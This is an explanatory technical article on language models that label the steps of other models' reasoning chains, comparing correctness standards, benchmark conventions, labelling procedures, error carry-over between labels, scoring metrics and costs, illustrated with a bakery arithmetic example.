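# Using a language model to judge another model's reasoning steps: recursive labelling, self-verification and error propagation

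## What counts as a correct reasoning step

A language model, a program trained to continue text, can work through a problem by writing intermediate steps before answering. These steps form a *chain*, which many papers call a chain of thought. The same model or another one can then mark each step as correct or incorrect. The model that marks the steps is the *judge*, and its verdict on a single step is a *label*.

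Researchers want labels on steps because the final answer reveals little about how a model reached it. Lee and Hockenmaier's survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) cites a figure of 51.8% for chains of reasoning that reach the right answer through faulty steps on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. Step labels show where a chain went wrong, so that a person or a model can fix it. They also help a judge pick the best of many chains written for the same problem. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI trained a judge on human labels and scored each chain by multiplying its steps' probabilities of being correct. By keeping the top-scoring chain for each problem, they solved 78.2% of a sample of competition problems. Such a trained judge is called a *process reward model* because its scores can also serve as rewards when developers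 train the model that writes the chains.

If a model judges reasoning steps one at a time and can see its own earlier labels, an early wrong label might cause errors in later ones. To measure this effect, researchers need correct reference labels, which they produce in different ways.

### Truth, validity and soundness

Labelling a step correct can mean that its statement is true, that the statement follows from the steps it uses, or both. We can call these three standards *truth*, *validity* and *soundness*, which is close to how logicians use the words.

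In *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025) give each statement a "veracity" variable, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. In one set-up, they take correct proofs about made-up categories and negate some of the statements. A negated statement counts as incorrect whatever comes before it.

A step is valid if it follows from the claims it relies on, whether or not those claims are true. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) break a mathematical proof into modules and have a model check each one, assuming that the modules it uses are correct. A false conclusion can pass this check if it follows from something false. A true conclusion can also be invalid if it does not follow from its premises, and *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning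 Chains* (2025) distinguishes claims that do not follow from their premises from those that are provably false. Lee and Hockenmaier also describe a looser definition of validity, under which a step only has to avoid contradicting earlier steps. A true but irrelevant remark meets the looser definition but not the stricter one.

Soundness combines the two. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta et al., 2025) defines it using a step's *premises*, a minimal set of earlier steps that suffices to check it, so that removing any one makes the check impossible. A step is correct if it contains no mathematical or logical error and its premises are also correct. A step with an error of its own is a "native error". A step that follows validly from earlier steps, at least one of which is wrong, is an "accumulation error", called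 an **inherited error** from here on. Because premises must themselves have correct premises, one error can make any number of later steps incorrect, even if each follows validly.

A bakery has 4 trays of 6 rolls and 3 trays of 5 buns, and a roll costs 2 dollars. A model has to work out how much all the rolls sell for and whether there are enough rolls and buns for 35 guests to have one each. It writes five steps and makes an error in step 2, where 3 × 5 should give 15.

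| Step | Rests on | Truth | Validity | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rolls: 4 × 6 = 24 | the problem | correct | correct | correct |
| 2. Buns: 3 × 5 = 18 | the problem | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| 3. Pieces in all: 24 + 18 = 42 | steps 1 and 2 | incorrect | correct | incorrect |
| 4. The rolls sell for 24 × 2 = 48 dollars | step 1 | correct | correct | correct |
| 5. There are enough pieces for 35 guests | step 3 | correct | correct | incorrect |

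Step 4 does not involve the buns, so it is correct on every standard even though it comes after the slip. Step 3 adds correctly but uses a wrong number. Step 5 is hard to judge because its statement is true, given that the bakery has 39 pieces, but its reasoning relies on the false total of 42 from step 3. Steps 3 and 5 are both inherited errors, although only step 3 states something false. The model's final answer, 48 dollars and yes, is right.

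The standards disagree less about which step is the first error. Every step before the first unsound one is sound, so that step cannot have inherited its fault and must also be invalid. Validity and soundness therefore always identify the same first error. Truth can identify a later one, but only when a chain contains a true statement that does not follow from anything, such as "buns are bigger than rolls, so there are fewer buns". A chain in which every step is valid therefore contains no false statements, provided the given facts are true and no step depends on itself in a circle. This is why Barkallah and colleagues can let each module rely on the others being correct.

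Some step scores measure something other than correctness. Lee and Hockenmaier list four criteria:

- *groundedness*, whether a step agrees with the facts in the question;
- *validity*, which in their usage covers both following from earlier steps and being correct;
- *coherence*, whether earlier steps have supplied what a step needs (a chain that suddenly adds 42 to 16 without saying where the 42 came from fails here);
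- *utility*, whether a step helps to reach the right answer.

Developers often train judges on utility because they can estimate it from final answers, without paying anyone to read the steps. But Kim and colleagues point out that such a judge can reward steps that are useful but wrong. In the bakery example, step 2 contains an error but has high utility, because a model that continues from 18 buns will very likely still give the right answer.

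### What datasets do after the first mistake

Lightman and colleagues published their labels as PRM800K, which contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to 12,000 problems. People marked each step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if the case was unclear, for instance a technically valid but poor suggestion. The labels stop at the first incorrect step, for two reasons that leave open how later steps should be labelled. Lightman and colleagues wanted a simple comparison with training on final answers, in which step labels would add only the location of the first mistake. They also wanted to keep labelling costs down, since anyone who decides whether a solution is correct without an answer key has to look for its first mistake anyway.

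Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, cut their chains at the same place because they found the later labels ambiguous. They needed clean labels to detect faulty steps from the internal computations of the model that wrote them. In one of their examples, a model evaluating a logical expression drops a pair of parentheses in step 2, then evaluates parts of the altered expression correctly, so it is unclear whether those later steps count as correct. To check their labels, four of the authors marked about 700 steps, with at least two people marking each step. They agreed with one another 87.3% of the time, and their consensus agreed with a judge model 84.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.42 and 0.26 respectively, though kappa runs low when nearly all steps fall into one class. The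 vast majority of the disagreements concerned steps after a first mistake. The judge model's prompt listed criteria such as accurate truth values and sound logic but gave no rule for inherited errors, so part of the disagreement probably comes from the lack of a convention rather than from careless reading.

*ProcessBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark of mathematical solutions, also leaves out the later steps. The judge returns the position of the earliest error, counting from 0, or −1 if all steps are correct. For the bakery chain, the correct response is 1. This avoids most of the dispute, since the standards mostly give the same first error, but the score contains no information about steps 3 to 5.

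*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) labels every step and takes the strict view. The benchmark contains 1,860 steps from 200 solutions that leading models wrote to olympiad-level problems. Its instructions to human annotators forbid "error carried forward" grading, the school practice of giving credit for correct work on a wrong intermediate result. If step 1 reads 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8, both are incorrect. This rule follows mathematics competitions, where only a fully correct solution earns full points. Annotators also reject a step that invokes a theorem without meeting its conditions, so a true statement with too little support is marked incorrect. Applied to the bakery chain, these instructions give the labels in the soundness column. The judge's prompt contains the same rule about inherited errors.

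*AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes a finer distinction between steps that only repeat an earlier mistake and steps that rely on it. Its 3,872 reasoning chains answer questions about sound recordings. A step is *locally valid* if it follows coherently from its immediate context and adds no new unsupported claim. A locally valid step that only restates or organises what came before is correct, even after a mistake. A step is incorrect if it treats the mistake as fact and uses it to move the reasoning forward, rule out an answer or reach a conclusion. For example, if an early step reports a dog's bark that is not in the recording and a later step chooses an answer because of the bark, the later step is incorrect, and annotators give it the same error type as the original mistake.

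Suppose the bakery reasoning chain had an extra line after step 2, "So there are 24 rolls and 18 buns." Annotators for the audio benchmark would mark it correct because it only restates earlier steps. Under the Hard2Verify instructions it is incorrect because it repeats an error, and it is also false. The two datasets would agree about step 3, which uses the 18. It will not always be this clear whether a step restates an earlier result or uses it.

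These differences matter when someone compares a judge across benchmarks or moves a method from one to another. Barkallah and colleagues, for instance, check modules for validity but test their method on Hard2Verify, where the labels express soundness. Their method always includes a model call that collects the errors reported for the modules and judges how serious they are, since some are only typos or harmless ambiguities. On Hard2Verify, this call also decides which of the original steps to mark as incorrect.

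### Chains that repair themselves

All of these conventions fit a chain that runs straight from the problem to the answer, but newer models often notice a mistake and go back. Suppose the bakery chain continues with a step 6: "Wait, 3 × 5 is 15, so there are 39 pieces, which is still enough." This step corrects the earlier mistake and does not derive anything from it. A dataset that stops at step 2 contains no label for step 6, and a rule that rejects everything after the first mistake marks this good correction as incorrect.

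*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (Gan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to earlier training methods and proposes labelling the state of the reasoning so far. A *break* changes the state from valid to invalid, and a *repair* changes it back. In the bakery chain, the state after step 4 is invalid because an earlier error remains unresolved, even though step 4 itself contains no error. The state is valid again after step 6.

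Anyone who labels single steps has to decide whether a step that repairs an earlier one counts as correct, and whether the repaired step stays incorrect. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) counts the repairing step as correct, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) keeps the repaired step labelled incorrect.

### Two things called error propagation

So far, "propagation" has meant that an error in one step of the chain leads to errors in later steps, whether or not anyone judges the chain. Propagation can also happen in the judge. In one of the procedures Kim and colleagues test, the judge labels the steps in order, and as it labels each step, it sees the earlier steps and the labels it gave them. Its label for step 3 can then depend on its label for step 2. **Label carry-over** is the effect of earlier labels on later ones, whether the earlier labels are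 right or wrong.

Inherited errors and label carry-over can occur together, separately or not at all. The bakery chain supplies all four combinations, with soundness as the standard:

| | No label carry-over | Label carry-over |
|---|---|---|
| **No inherited error (step 4)** | The judge checks 24 × 2 = 48 and marks step 4 correct, whatever label it gave step 2. | The judge has marked step 2 incorrect and for that reason marks step 4 incorrect too, though step 4 does not use it. |
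| **Inherited error (step 3)** | The judge works out 3 × 5 again and marks step 3 incorrect, whatever label it gave step 2. | The judge has marked step 2 correct, relies on that label, and marks step 3 correct. |

Whether carry-over from one label to the next is a fault depends on the standard. Under validity, the correct label for step 3 does not depend on the label for step 2, so any influence is a distortion. Under soundness, the label for step 3 depends on whether step 2 is correct, so the judge can reasonably use its own earlier label. This helps if the earlier label is right, but a wrong one leads the judge to mislabel step 3 as well, even though it reasons correctly from that label.

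Two wrong labels in a row are also weak evidence of carry-over. A judge that computes 3 × 5 as 18 will mark both step 2 and step 3 correct even if it is given no labels. To distinguish carry-over from a repeated arithmetic error, an experimenter has to change the labels given to the judge and keep the chain the same.

### Scoring a judge against the key

The simplest score is **Hamming similarity**, the share of steps in a chain that the judge labels correctly. Kim and colleagues write it as $1 - \lVert v - v^* \rVert_1 / L$, where $v$ is the judge's list of zeros and ones, $v^*$ is the true list, and $L$ is the number of steps. The term $\lVert v - v^* \rVert_1$ is the number of positions where the lists differ.

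**Exact match** is the share of chains in which every label is right. It falls quickly as chains get longer. A judge that gets each label right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, labels 59% of five-step chains perfectly but only 25% of thirteen-step chains, the length of some proofs in Kim and colleagues' tests. For the same Hamming similarity, exact match is higher if mistakes cluster in a few chains. **First-error scoring** gives credit only for identifying the earliest incorrect step, or for correctly reporting that a chain has no errors.

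When most steps are correct, a judge can reach a high Hamming similarity without finding any errors. **Macro-F1** guards against this. For the label "incorrect", *precision* is the share of the judge's "incorrect" labels that are right, and *recall* is the share of truly incorrect steps that it finds. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of this F1 and the F1 for the label "correct", calculated the same way. Pandit and colleagues use a related score, *balanced F1*, which is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy on incorrect ones. They note that it equals the "F1" in ProcessBench.

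A judge that labels the bakery chain perfectly by the validity standard marks only step 2 incorrect. Scored against the soundness key, where steps 2, 3 and 5 are incorrect, it gets three of the five labels right. For "incorrect", its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/3, so F1 is 0.50. For "correct", its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1, so F1 is 0.67. The table compares this judge with one that marks every step correct and one that tosses a coin for each step. The coin's scores are averages over many chains like this one.

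| Score | Perfect by validity | Everything correct | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming similarity | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| First error found | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Balanced F1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

A judge can apply its own standard perfectly and still score no better than random guessing on balanced F1 if the labels follow a different standard. It is therefore worth checking which standard the prompt described before blaming the judge for a low score on later steps.

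The scores of a guessing judge also vary with the data. A coin flip always gets half of the labels right on average, and its exact match halves with each added step. For a judge that marks every step correct, the share of right labels equals the share of steps that are correct. In the grade-school problems from the computational-graph study by Zhao and colleagues, that share is 93.4%, partly because each solution is cut off after its first mistake, which removes any later errors. Marking every step correct there gives a macro-F1 of 0.48, against 0.38 for the coin flip, but a balanced F1 of 0.

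Random guessing scores much lower on finding the first error than on labelling every step. A judge that guesses at random finds a first error in step $k$ with probability $1/2^k$, because it has to accept every earlier step and then reject the right one. On the audio benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, a random judge scores 2.6 out of 100 on finding the first error and 44.2 on labelling all steps. Pandit and colleagues treat a balanced F1 of 50 as random guessing for both tasks, assuming that a guesser gets half of the correct items and half of the incorrect ones right. That baseline is fair for labels on single steps but far too high for first errors, because their solutions average about nine steps and a random judge accepts every step of a correct nine-step solution only once in 512 tries. A judge that scores 30 on finding the first error is below their baseline but can still be well above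 chance.

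## How the labels are obtained: all at once, by vote, or one after another

A judge's earlier labels can influence its later ones only if the judge can see them. A *factorisation* shows what the judge can see when it writes each label. It writes the probability of the whole list of labels as a product with one factor per label, and the judge can see whatever is to the right of the vertical bar in that label's factor. Below, $z_1, \dots, z_L$ are the steps of the chain, $v_1, \dots, v_L$ are their labels, and $x$ is everything before the steps in the prompt.

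Most of the prompts in this section come from Kim and colleagues, who compared four labelling procedures on open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In all four, $x$ contains five worked examples, the problem and its correct answer. The answer can be a large hint. Their logic problems end with a statement that is either true or false, and if the last step of the chain repeats that statement, the answer is also the step's label. The judge prompt in *ChainUQ* (2026) includes the chain's own conclusion instead of the correct answer, to avoid such leaks.

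### One query for the whole chain

In **one-shot labelling**, the judge reads the problem and all the numbered steps, then returns a list such as [true, false, true]. A program matches the entries to the steps in order. Kim and colleagues use a temperature of 0.01. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next *token* (a word or piece of a word), and at this setting the model almost always picks the most likely one.

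Since the judge returns all the labels in one answer, it is easy to assume that they cannot influence one another. But a language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the tokens before it. The factorisation is therefore

$$P(v_1, \dots, v_L \mid x, z_{1:L}) = \prod_{k=1}^{L} P(v_k \mid x, z_{1:L}, v_{1:k-1}).$$

One-shot labelling is open to label carry-over, just as recursive labelling is, because the judge's first two labels are already in its context when it writes the third.

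Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, measured this in lists of unrelated items. They gave small open models 25 items in one prompt, such as social-media comments or students' short answers, and the models wrote one verdict per item. Replacing the verdicts a model had already written with verdicts from another batch, while keeping the texts the same, changed 7 to 23% of the decisions that followed. Replacing the neighbouring texts instead changed 9 to 26%. The steps of a chain are related, so the size of the effect may differ there, but the mechanism is the same.

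An older study gives weaker evidence of the same effect. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) asked GPT-4 to score summaries for coherence and then consistency in one output. The two scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human raters. They attribute this to the way models generate text. However, a judge that formed a single overall impression of each summary would also give correlated scores, even in separate queries. Xie and Alanwar's swap rules out that explanation because it changes only the earlier verdicts.

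### Reasoning before the labels

Kim and colleagues also test a version in which the judge first writes out its reasoning, $r$, and then the list:

$$P(r \mid x, z_{1:L}) \prod_{k=1}^{L} P(v_k \mid x, z_{1:L}, r, v_{1:k-1}).$$

The judge's reasoning often already contains verdicts ("step 2 is wrong, since 3 × 5 is 15"), and the judge may simply copy them into the list. In that case, any carry-over happens in the reasoning.

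Some judges mix the two. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes one output format that contains only verdicts and another that puts a written rationale before each verdict. In the second format, when the judge starts to reason about step 3, its context already contains its verdict on step 2.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from a judge trained to reason in writing as it labels the steps one after another. The chain calculates the surface area of a block with a small cube cut out of one corner. Step 2 is that the cut removes three faces and exposes three new ones. The judge first expresses doubt about this, but marks the step correct after working through it. It then accepts step 3, that the area does not change, because this follows from step 2. After labelling the last step, it checks again whether a cut can leave the area unchanged, and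 keeps its labels. So a judge that reasons in writing can rely on an earlier verdict, but it can also reconsider that verdict before it finishes.

### Voting over many lists

**Majority-vote labelling** repeats one-shot labelling and counts. Kim and colleagues draw 50 lists at a temperature of 0.5, which gives some variety, and keep the most frequent label for each step. If $v_k^{(m)}$ is the label for step $k$ in list $m$, with 1 for correct, the result is

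$$\hat v_k = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad \frac{1}{50}\sum_{m=1}^{50} v_k^{(m)} > \frac{1}{2}.$$

Each list still has carry-over inside it. What the vote does is average over the earlier labels. With more and more lists, the share of "correct" labels for step $k$ approaches

$$P(v_k = 1 \mid x, z_{1:L}) = \sum_{v_{1:k-1}} P(v_{1:k-1} \mid x, z_{1:L})\, P(v_k = 1 \mid x, z_{1:L}, v_{1:k-1}).$$

An early mistake in 5 of the 50 lists can mislead later labels in those lists but will rarely change the result of the vote. If the same mistake occurs in 40 lists, voting won't correct it.

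Because the count is separate for each step, the winning list may be one that the judge never wrote, and it may not make sense. Take the first three steps of the bakery chain, where step 3 adds the rolls from step 1 to the buns from step 2. Suppose a judge that applies soundness returns these three lists:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List A | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
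| List B | incorrect | correct | incorrect |
| List C | correct | correct | correct |
| Majority | correct | correct | incorrect |

Each list of labels is consistent, because step 3 is marked correct only when both of its premises are. By majority vote, both premises are correct but step 3, which adds them, is incorrect, even though no list marks step 3 incorrect because of the addition itself.

Kim and colleagues count votes, but a judge can also average probabilities. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) samples several written checks of a step and averages the probability of "Yes" after each, so a check that gives a probability near 0 or 1 influences the result more than one that gives a probability near 0.5.

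### One query per step

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, describe **stepwise labelling without labels**. For each step $k$, they send the model the chain up to and including that step and ask for a yes or no. The next query contains one more step but none of the earlier verdicts:

$$\prod_{k=1}^{L} P(v_k \mid x, z_{1:k}).$$

No label appears to the right of the bar, so label carry-over is impossible, though the judge can still repeat a mistake.

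*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses the same factorisation for a trained judge, which predicts from the question and the steps so far whether a step contains an error. A developer with access to the judge's probabilities can read off a probability after each step in a single pass, without separate queries or labels added to the text. This works because the model processes text from left to right, so its prediction at the end of step 3 depends only on the text up to that point.

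Tyen and colleagues noticed that models found fault with error-free chains more often when they judged every step than when they gave the position of the first mistake in a single answer. They suggest that each call has some chance of raising a false alarm. With an independent 5% chance per step, a judge would wrongly reject at least one step in about 40% of correct ten-step chains. This risk comes from giving ten verdicts, so it also applies when the judge lists all ten in one answer.

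**Recursive labelling** adds the labels. It works as follows:

1. Send the judge the problem and step 1, and record its label.
2. Write that label after step 1, add step 2, and ask for the label of step 2 only.
3. Carry on in this way until the last step has a label.

With the bakery chain in the template that Kim and colleagues use for mathematics, the third query would look roughly like this:

```
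Problem: A bakery has 4 trays of 6 rolls and 3 trays of 5 buns ...
Answer: 48 dollars, yes
Solution steps (with labels so far)
Step 1: Rolls: 4 × 6 = 24. Label: true
Step 2: Buns: 3 × 5 = 18. Label: true
Step 3: Pieces in all: 24 + 18 = 42. Label:
```

A closing line asks for the last label only. The factorisation is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{L} P(v_k \mid x, z_{1:k}, v_{1:k-1}).$$

In Kim and colleagues' printed logic example, each earlier label also has the tag "(self verified)", which presents it as already checked by the judge. Their mathematics and commonsense examples do not have this tag. If the printed examples match the prompts they ran, the procedure differed slightly between tasks, and the tag might strengthen carry-over in the logic task.

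The judge can pass on more than labels. In GenPRM, Zhao and colleagues give the judge all of its earlier written checks, along with the output of any programs it wrote to test the steps. A bad argument for accepting step 2 would then be part of the judge's input at step 3. But a program that multiplies 3 by 5 prints 15 regardless of the judge's earlier conclusions, so the record may also contain the information needed to correct the mistake. *ARBOR* (2026) combines all three methods to label what each step does, not whether it is correct. Its judge labels fifteen steps at a time, with the previous fifteen and their labels as input, and the final labels are chosen by a vote over five samples.

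### What differs between the procedures

| Procedure | Later steps | Earlier labels | What it can never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | visible | visible in the list so far | change a label after writing it |
| One-shot after reasoning | visible | visible in the reasoning and the list | change a label in the final list, though it can rethink a draft |
| Majority vote | visible | visible within each sample | overrule a mistake that most samples share |
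| Stepwise without labels | hidden | hidden | build on a verdict it has already reached |
| Recursive | hidden | visible beside each step | change an earlier label when a later step exposes the mistake |

In both one-shot and recursive labelling, the judge can see its earlier labels. The methods differ in whether the judge can also see later steps, whether each label appears beside its step or in a separate list, and how many queries the judge answers.

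Later steps can affect the labels a good deal. If the bakery chain later includes "Wait, 3 × 5 is 15", a one-shot judge has this correction in view when it labels step 2, but a recursive judge does not. If recursive labelling scores lower than one-shot labelling on the same chains, carry-over is therefore only one possible reason. A cleaner test would compare recursive labelling with stepwise labelling in which the judge is not shown its earlier labels, because the visible steps and the number of queries would be the same. Kim and colleagues did not include this second procedure in their comparison.

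A judge that is queried once per step can still be shown the later steps. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes the whole solution in each query. Its prompt allows the judge to use later steps to see where the solution is heading, but requires it to base its verdict on what came before. It is hard to be sure that a judge obeys such an instruction.

### A wrong label in the printed prompt

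The recursive logic prompt that Kim and colleagues print happens to contain a wrong label. The context is a list of made-up facts, including "Polly is a jompus" and "Jompuses are overcast". The question is whether Polly is overcast, and the prompt gives the answer as true. The steps look like this:

| Step | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Polly is a jompus. | true (self verified) |
| Jompuses are overcast. | false (self verified) |
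| Polly is overcast. | (the judge's next label) |

The judge should label the last step "true" by all three standards from the previous section, because the statement is true, it follows from the two steps above it, and both of those steps are in the context. A judge will get this right whether it checks the context or just copies the answer.

A judge that relies on its own label for the second step can go wrong in two ways. It may reject the last step because that step depends on one it has already rejected. Or it may take "false" to mean that jompuses are not overcast, and conclude that Polly is not overcast either. The second reading is natural because the errors in this dataset are negated statements, so rejecting a statement amounts to asserting its opposite.

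The printed part of the prompt has no rule for what to do when the context conflicts with an earlier label. But in the logic prompt for their own search method, Kim and colleagues define a step as true if it follows from the context. Under that rule, the judge should ignore the label it gave the second step.

The labels in this example are probably only there to show the format, not to record a mistake that a judge made. The one-shot example for the same chain has the labels false, true, false, and so rejects "Polly is a jompus", which is also in the context. But the same situation will arise in a real run whenever a judge wrongly rejects a step that a later step relies on.

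### Costs for a ten-step chain

The table assumes that the instructions, worked examples and problem take up 1,000 tokens, each step 30 and each label 2. For written reasoning, it uses GenPRM's average output on competition problems, about 345 tokens per step. Servers can store their computations for text they have already processed (*prefix caching*), so the table gives the amount of text read with and without it. The table leaves out the short closing instructions.

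| Procedure | Queries | Tokens read without caching | Tokens read with caching | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 1 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 20 |
| One-shot after reasoning | 1 | 1,300 | 1,300 | 3,470 |
| Majority vote over 50 lists | 50 | 65,000 | 1,300 | 1,000 |
| Stepwise without labels | 10 | 11,650 | 1,300 | 20 |
| Recursive | 10 | 11,740 | 1,318 | 20 |

Without caching, the stepwise procedures process about nine times as many input tokens as one-shot labelling, mostly because they process the same 1,000 tokens ten times. The labels add almost nothing to the total. With caching, the difference nearly disappears, provided that each query reaches a machine that still holds the stored text. *From Generation to Scoring* (2026) describes a working system at LinkedIn that checks members' profiles against lists of qualifications. In that system, separate queries without caching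 process about 770 input tokens per label, compared with about 63 for prompts that combine several qualifications.

Written reasoning takes more computation than any of this because the model has to produce it token by token. It can also grow too long. When Khalifa and colleagues used a reasoning model as a judge without further training, its accurate checks usually took fewer than 3,000 tokens, but many inaccurate ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000 as the model repeated itself or tried to solve the problem from scratch.

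The two stepwise procedures differ in how long they take. If the queries don't include earlier labels, all ten can run at once. In recursive labelling, each query needs the label from the one before, so a single chain takes ten rounds, although a server can work on many chains at the same time. Guo and colleagues compared sequential and parallel queries for a judge that did not use earlier labels. With the model QwQ-32B, checking the solutions step by step took 23.8 hours in sequence and 9.9 hours in parallel, while giving one verdict on each whole solution took 8.0 hours. The stepwise method cost about 2.6 times as much as the single verdict with each of the four models tested. The solutions averaged five steps, so the cost rose by a smaller factor than the number of queries.

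### Going back to change a label

None of these procedures lets a judge revise a finished label. If a recursive judge accepts "3 × 5 = 18" in step 2 and then reads the correction in step 6, it can mark step 6 correct but can't change the label on step 2.

The search method that Kim and colleagues propose, *Veracity Search*, does allow this. It treats the whole list as a guess to improve:

1. Build a first list by choosing labels one at a time, each time keeping the one that scores better.
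2. Pick a step at random and flip its label.
3. Keep the flip if the new list scores higher. If it scores lower, keep it with a probability that depends on how much lower.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 200 times in their main experiments.

The score is the probability that the model assigns to the labels followed by the correct answer $y$, which this time is not part of $x$:

$$R(v) = P(v \mid x, z_{1:L})\, P(y \mid x, z_{1:L}, v).$$

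Each round is fast because the model only scores lists instead of writing them. On a single graphics card, 100 rounds took about 13 seconds for a chain of eleven steps.

Any label can change at any point in the search, but earlier labels still affect how later ones are scored. The score's first factor is again a product over labels in order, so a list can score higher simply because its later labels fit its earlier ones, whether or not they are right. The second factor can counteract this, since wrong labels should make the correct answer less likely, but it requires the correct answer to be known already. Kim and colleagues therefore use the labels found by the search to train a judge that does one-shot labelling without being given the answer.

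## What probability theory predicts about mistakes passing from label to label

In recursive labelling, every label the judge gives becomes part of its next query. The harm a wrong label can do depends on the judge's accuracy after a right label and its accuracy after a wrong one. A probability model with just these two numbers gives some surprising predictions.

### A two-state model

Suppose the judge labels a step correctly with probability $a$ if its previous label was right and with probability $b$ if it was wrong. If $p_k$ is the probability that label $k$ is right, then

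$$p_k = a\,p_{k-1} + b\,(1 - p_{k-1}).$$

No wrong label comes before the first step, so $p_0 = 1$ and $p_1 = a$. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.6$, accuracy on the first four steps is 0.900, 0.870, 0.861 and 0.858. It settles where $p_k = p_{k-1}$, which gives

$$p^* = \frac{b}{1 - a + b} = \frac{0.6}{0.7} \approx 0.857.$$

Each step multiplies the distance from $p^*$ by $a - b$, here 0.3, so accuracy has almost reached $p^*$ after four steps.

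The difference $a - b$ measures how strongly each label affects the next. Changing one label from right to wrong lowers the next label's chance of being right by $a - b$, the one after that by $(a-b)^2$, and so on. In a long chain, this causes $(a-b)/(1-a+b)$ further mistakes on average, or 0.43 in the example. If $b = 0$, the judge never recovers from a mistake and $p_k = a^k$.

The table shows ten-step chains with $a = 0.9$. The last column gives the exact-match score of a judge with the same average accuracy whose mistakes are independent.

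| $b$ | Accuracy on step 10 | Average accuracy | Exact match | Exact match if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.005 |

So even with carry-over, accuracy in a long chain falls a little and then stays level, unless $b$ is close to zero. If a judge's accuracy keeps falling through a long chain, the later steps may be harder, or the probability model may be too simple. The probability model assumes that only the latest label matters, while a recursive judge sees all of them. In the bakery chain, for example, step 4 uses step 1, so a wrong label on step 1 could mislead the judge at step 4. The probability model also treats wrongly accepting a step and wrongly rejecting one as the same kind of mistake.

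### Why mistakes cluster

Exact match is the same in every row because it doesn't depend on $b$. A judge that gets all ten labels right never labels a step after a mistake, so the probability of an exact match is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. Independent labels with the settled accuracy of 0.857 would all be right in only 21% of chains. The table has 23% because the first few labels are slightly more accurate. With carry-over, the label after a mistake is wrong 40% of the time instead of 14%, so the same number of mistakes are concentrated in fewer chains.

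Because of this, two procedures can rank differently on Hamming similarity and exact match. Suppose a judge that doesn't see its earlier labels gets each label right with probability 0.88, independently of the others. It scores higher than the recursive judge on Hamming similarity (0.88 versus 0.86) but lower on exact match (0.28 versus 0.35). The same happens for any independent accuracy between about 0.863 and 0.9.

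First-error scoring also doesn't depend on $b$, because it requires every label up to the first error to be right. A benchmark such as ProcessBench, which uses only this score, can therefore show whether seeing right labels helps or hurts a recursive judge, but not whether wrong labels mislead it.

Mistakes can also cluster without carry-over. Suppose a judge with no carry-over gets 95% of labels right on easy chains and 78% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Its Hamming similarity is 0.865 and its exact match is 0.34, almost the same as the recursive judge's scores. Changing the earlier labels in the prompt, as described in the first section, would distinguish the two judges.

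### Classifier chains

Machine-learning researchers met this problem well before language models, when assigning several yes-or-no labels to one item, such as topic tags for a news article. A *classifier chain* has one classifier per label, and each classifier receives the item plus the outputs of the classifiers before it. *Classifier Chains* (Read, Pfahringer and colleagues, 2019) writes the probability of the whole list of labels as a product with the same form as the factorisation for recursive labelling.

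A standard classifier chain, like a recursive judge, fixes each label before moving to the next. This can miss the most probable list even if every probability is accurate. In a three-label example from Read and colleagues, taking the more likely value each time gives the list 1, 0, 1, which has probability 0.268, but the list 0, 1, 0 has probability 0.288. Lists that start with 1 are more probable in total, but none of them is the most probable list. Choosing the most probable list gives the highest expected exact match, so fixing labels one at a time can lower exact match even when no label is misleading. A search over whole lists, like the one Kim and colleagues use, is one way to avoid this.

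A second problem is that each classifier learns from true earlier labels but then has to work with predicted ones, which can be wrong (Senge, del Coz and Hüllermeier, 2019, *Rectifying Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification*). If each prediction is wrong independently with probability $\varepsilon$, classifier $j$ receives an error-free input with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{j-1}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this probability is 39% for the tenth label.

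They tested this on three standard data sets by putting the labels in 500 random orders and comparing the chain at each position with separate classifiers that took no labels as input. On two data sets the chain was worse from the start, and the gap widened at later positions. On the third it was better in the first few positions and worse later.

A second experiment used artificial data and varied how strongly the labels depended on one another. With strong dependence, chaining helped when there were few labels, but the gain did not last beyond 15 labels. With weak dependence, chaining was already worse with five labels.

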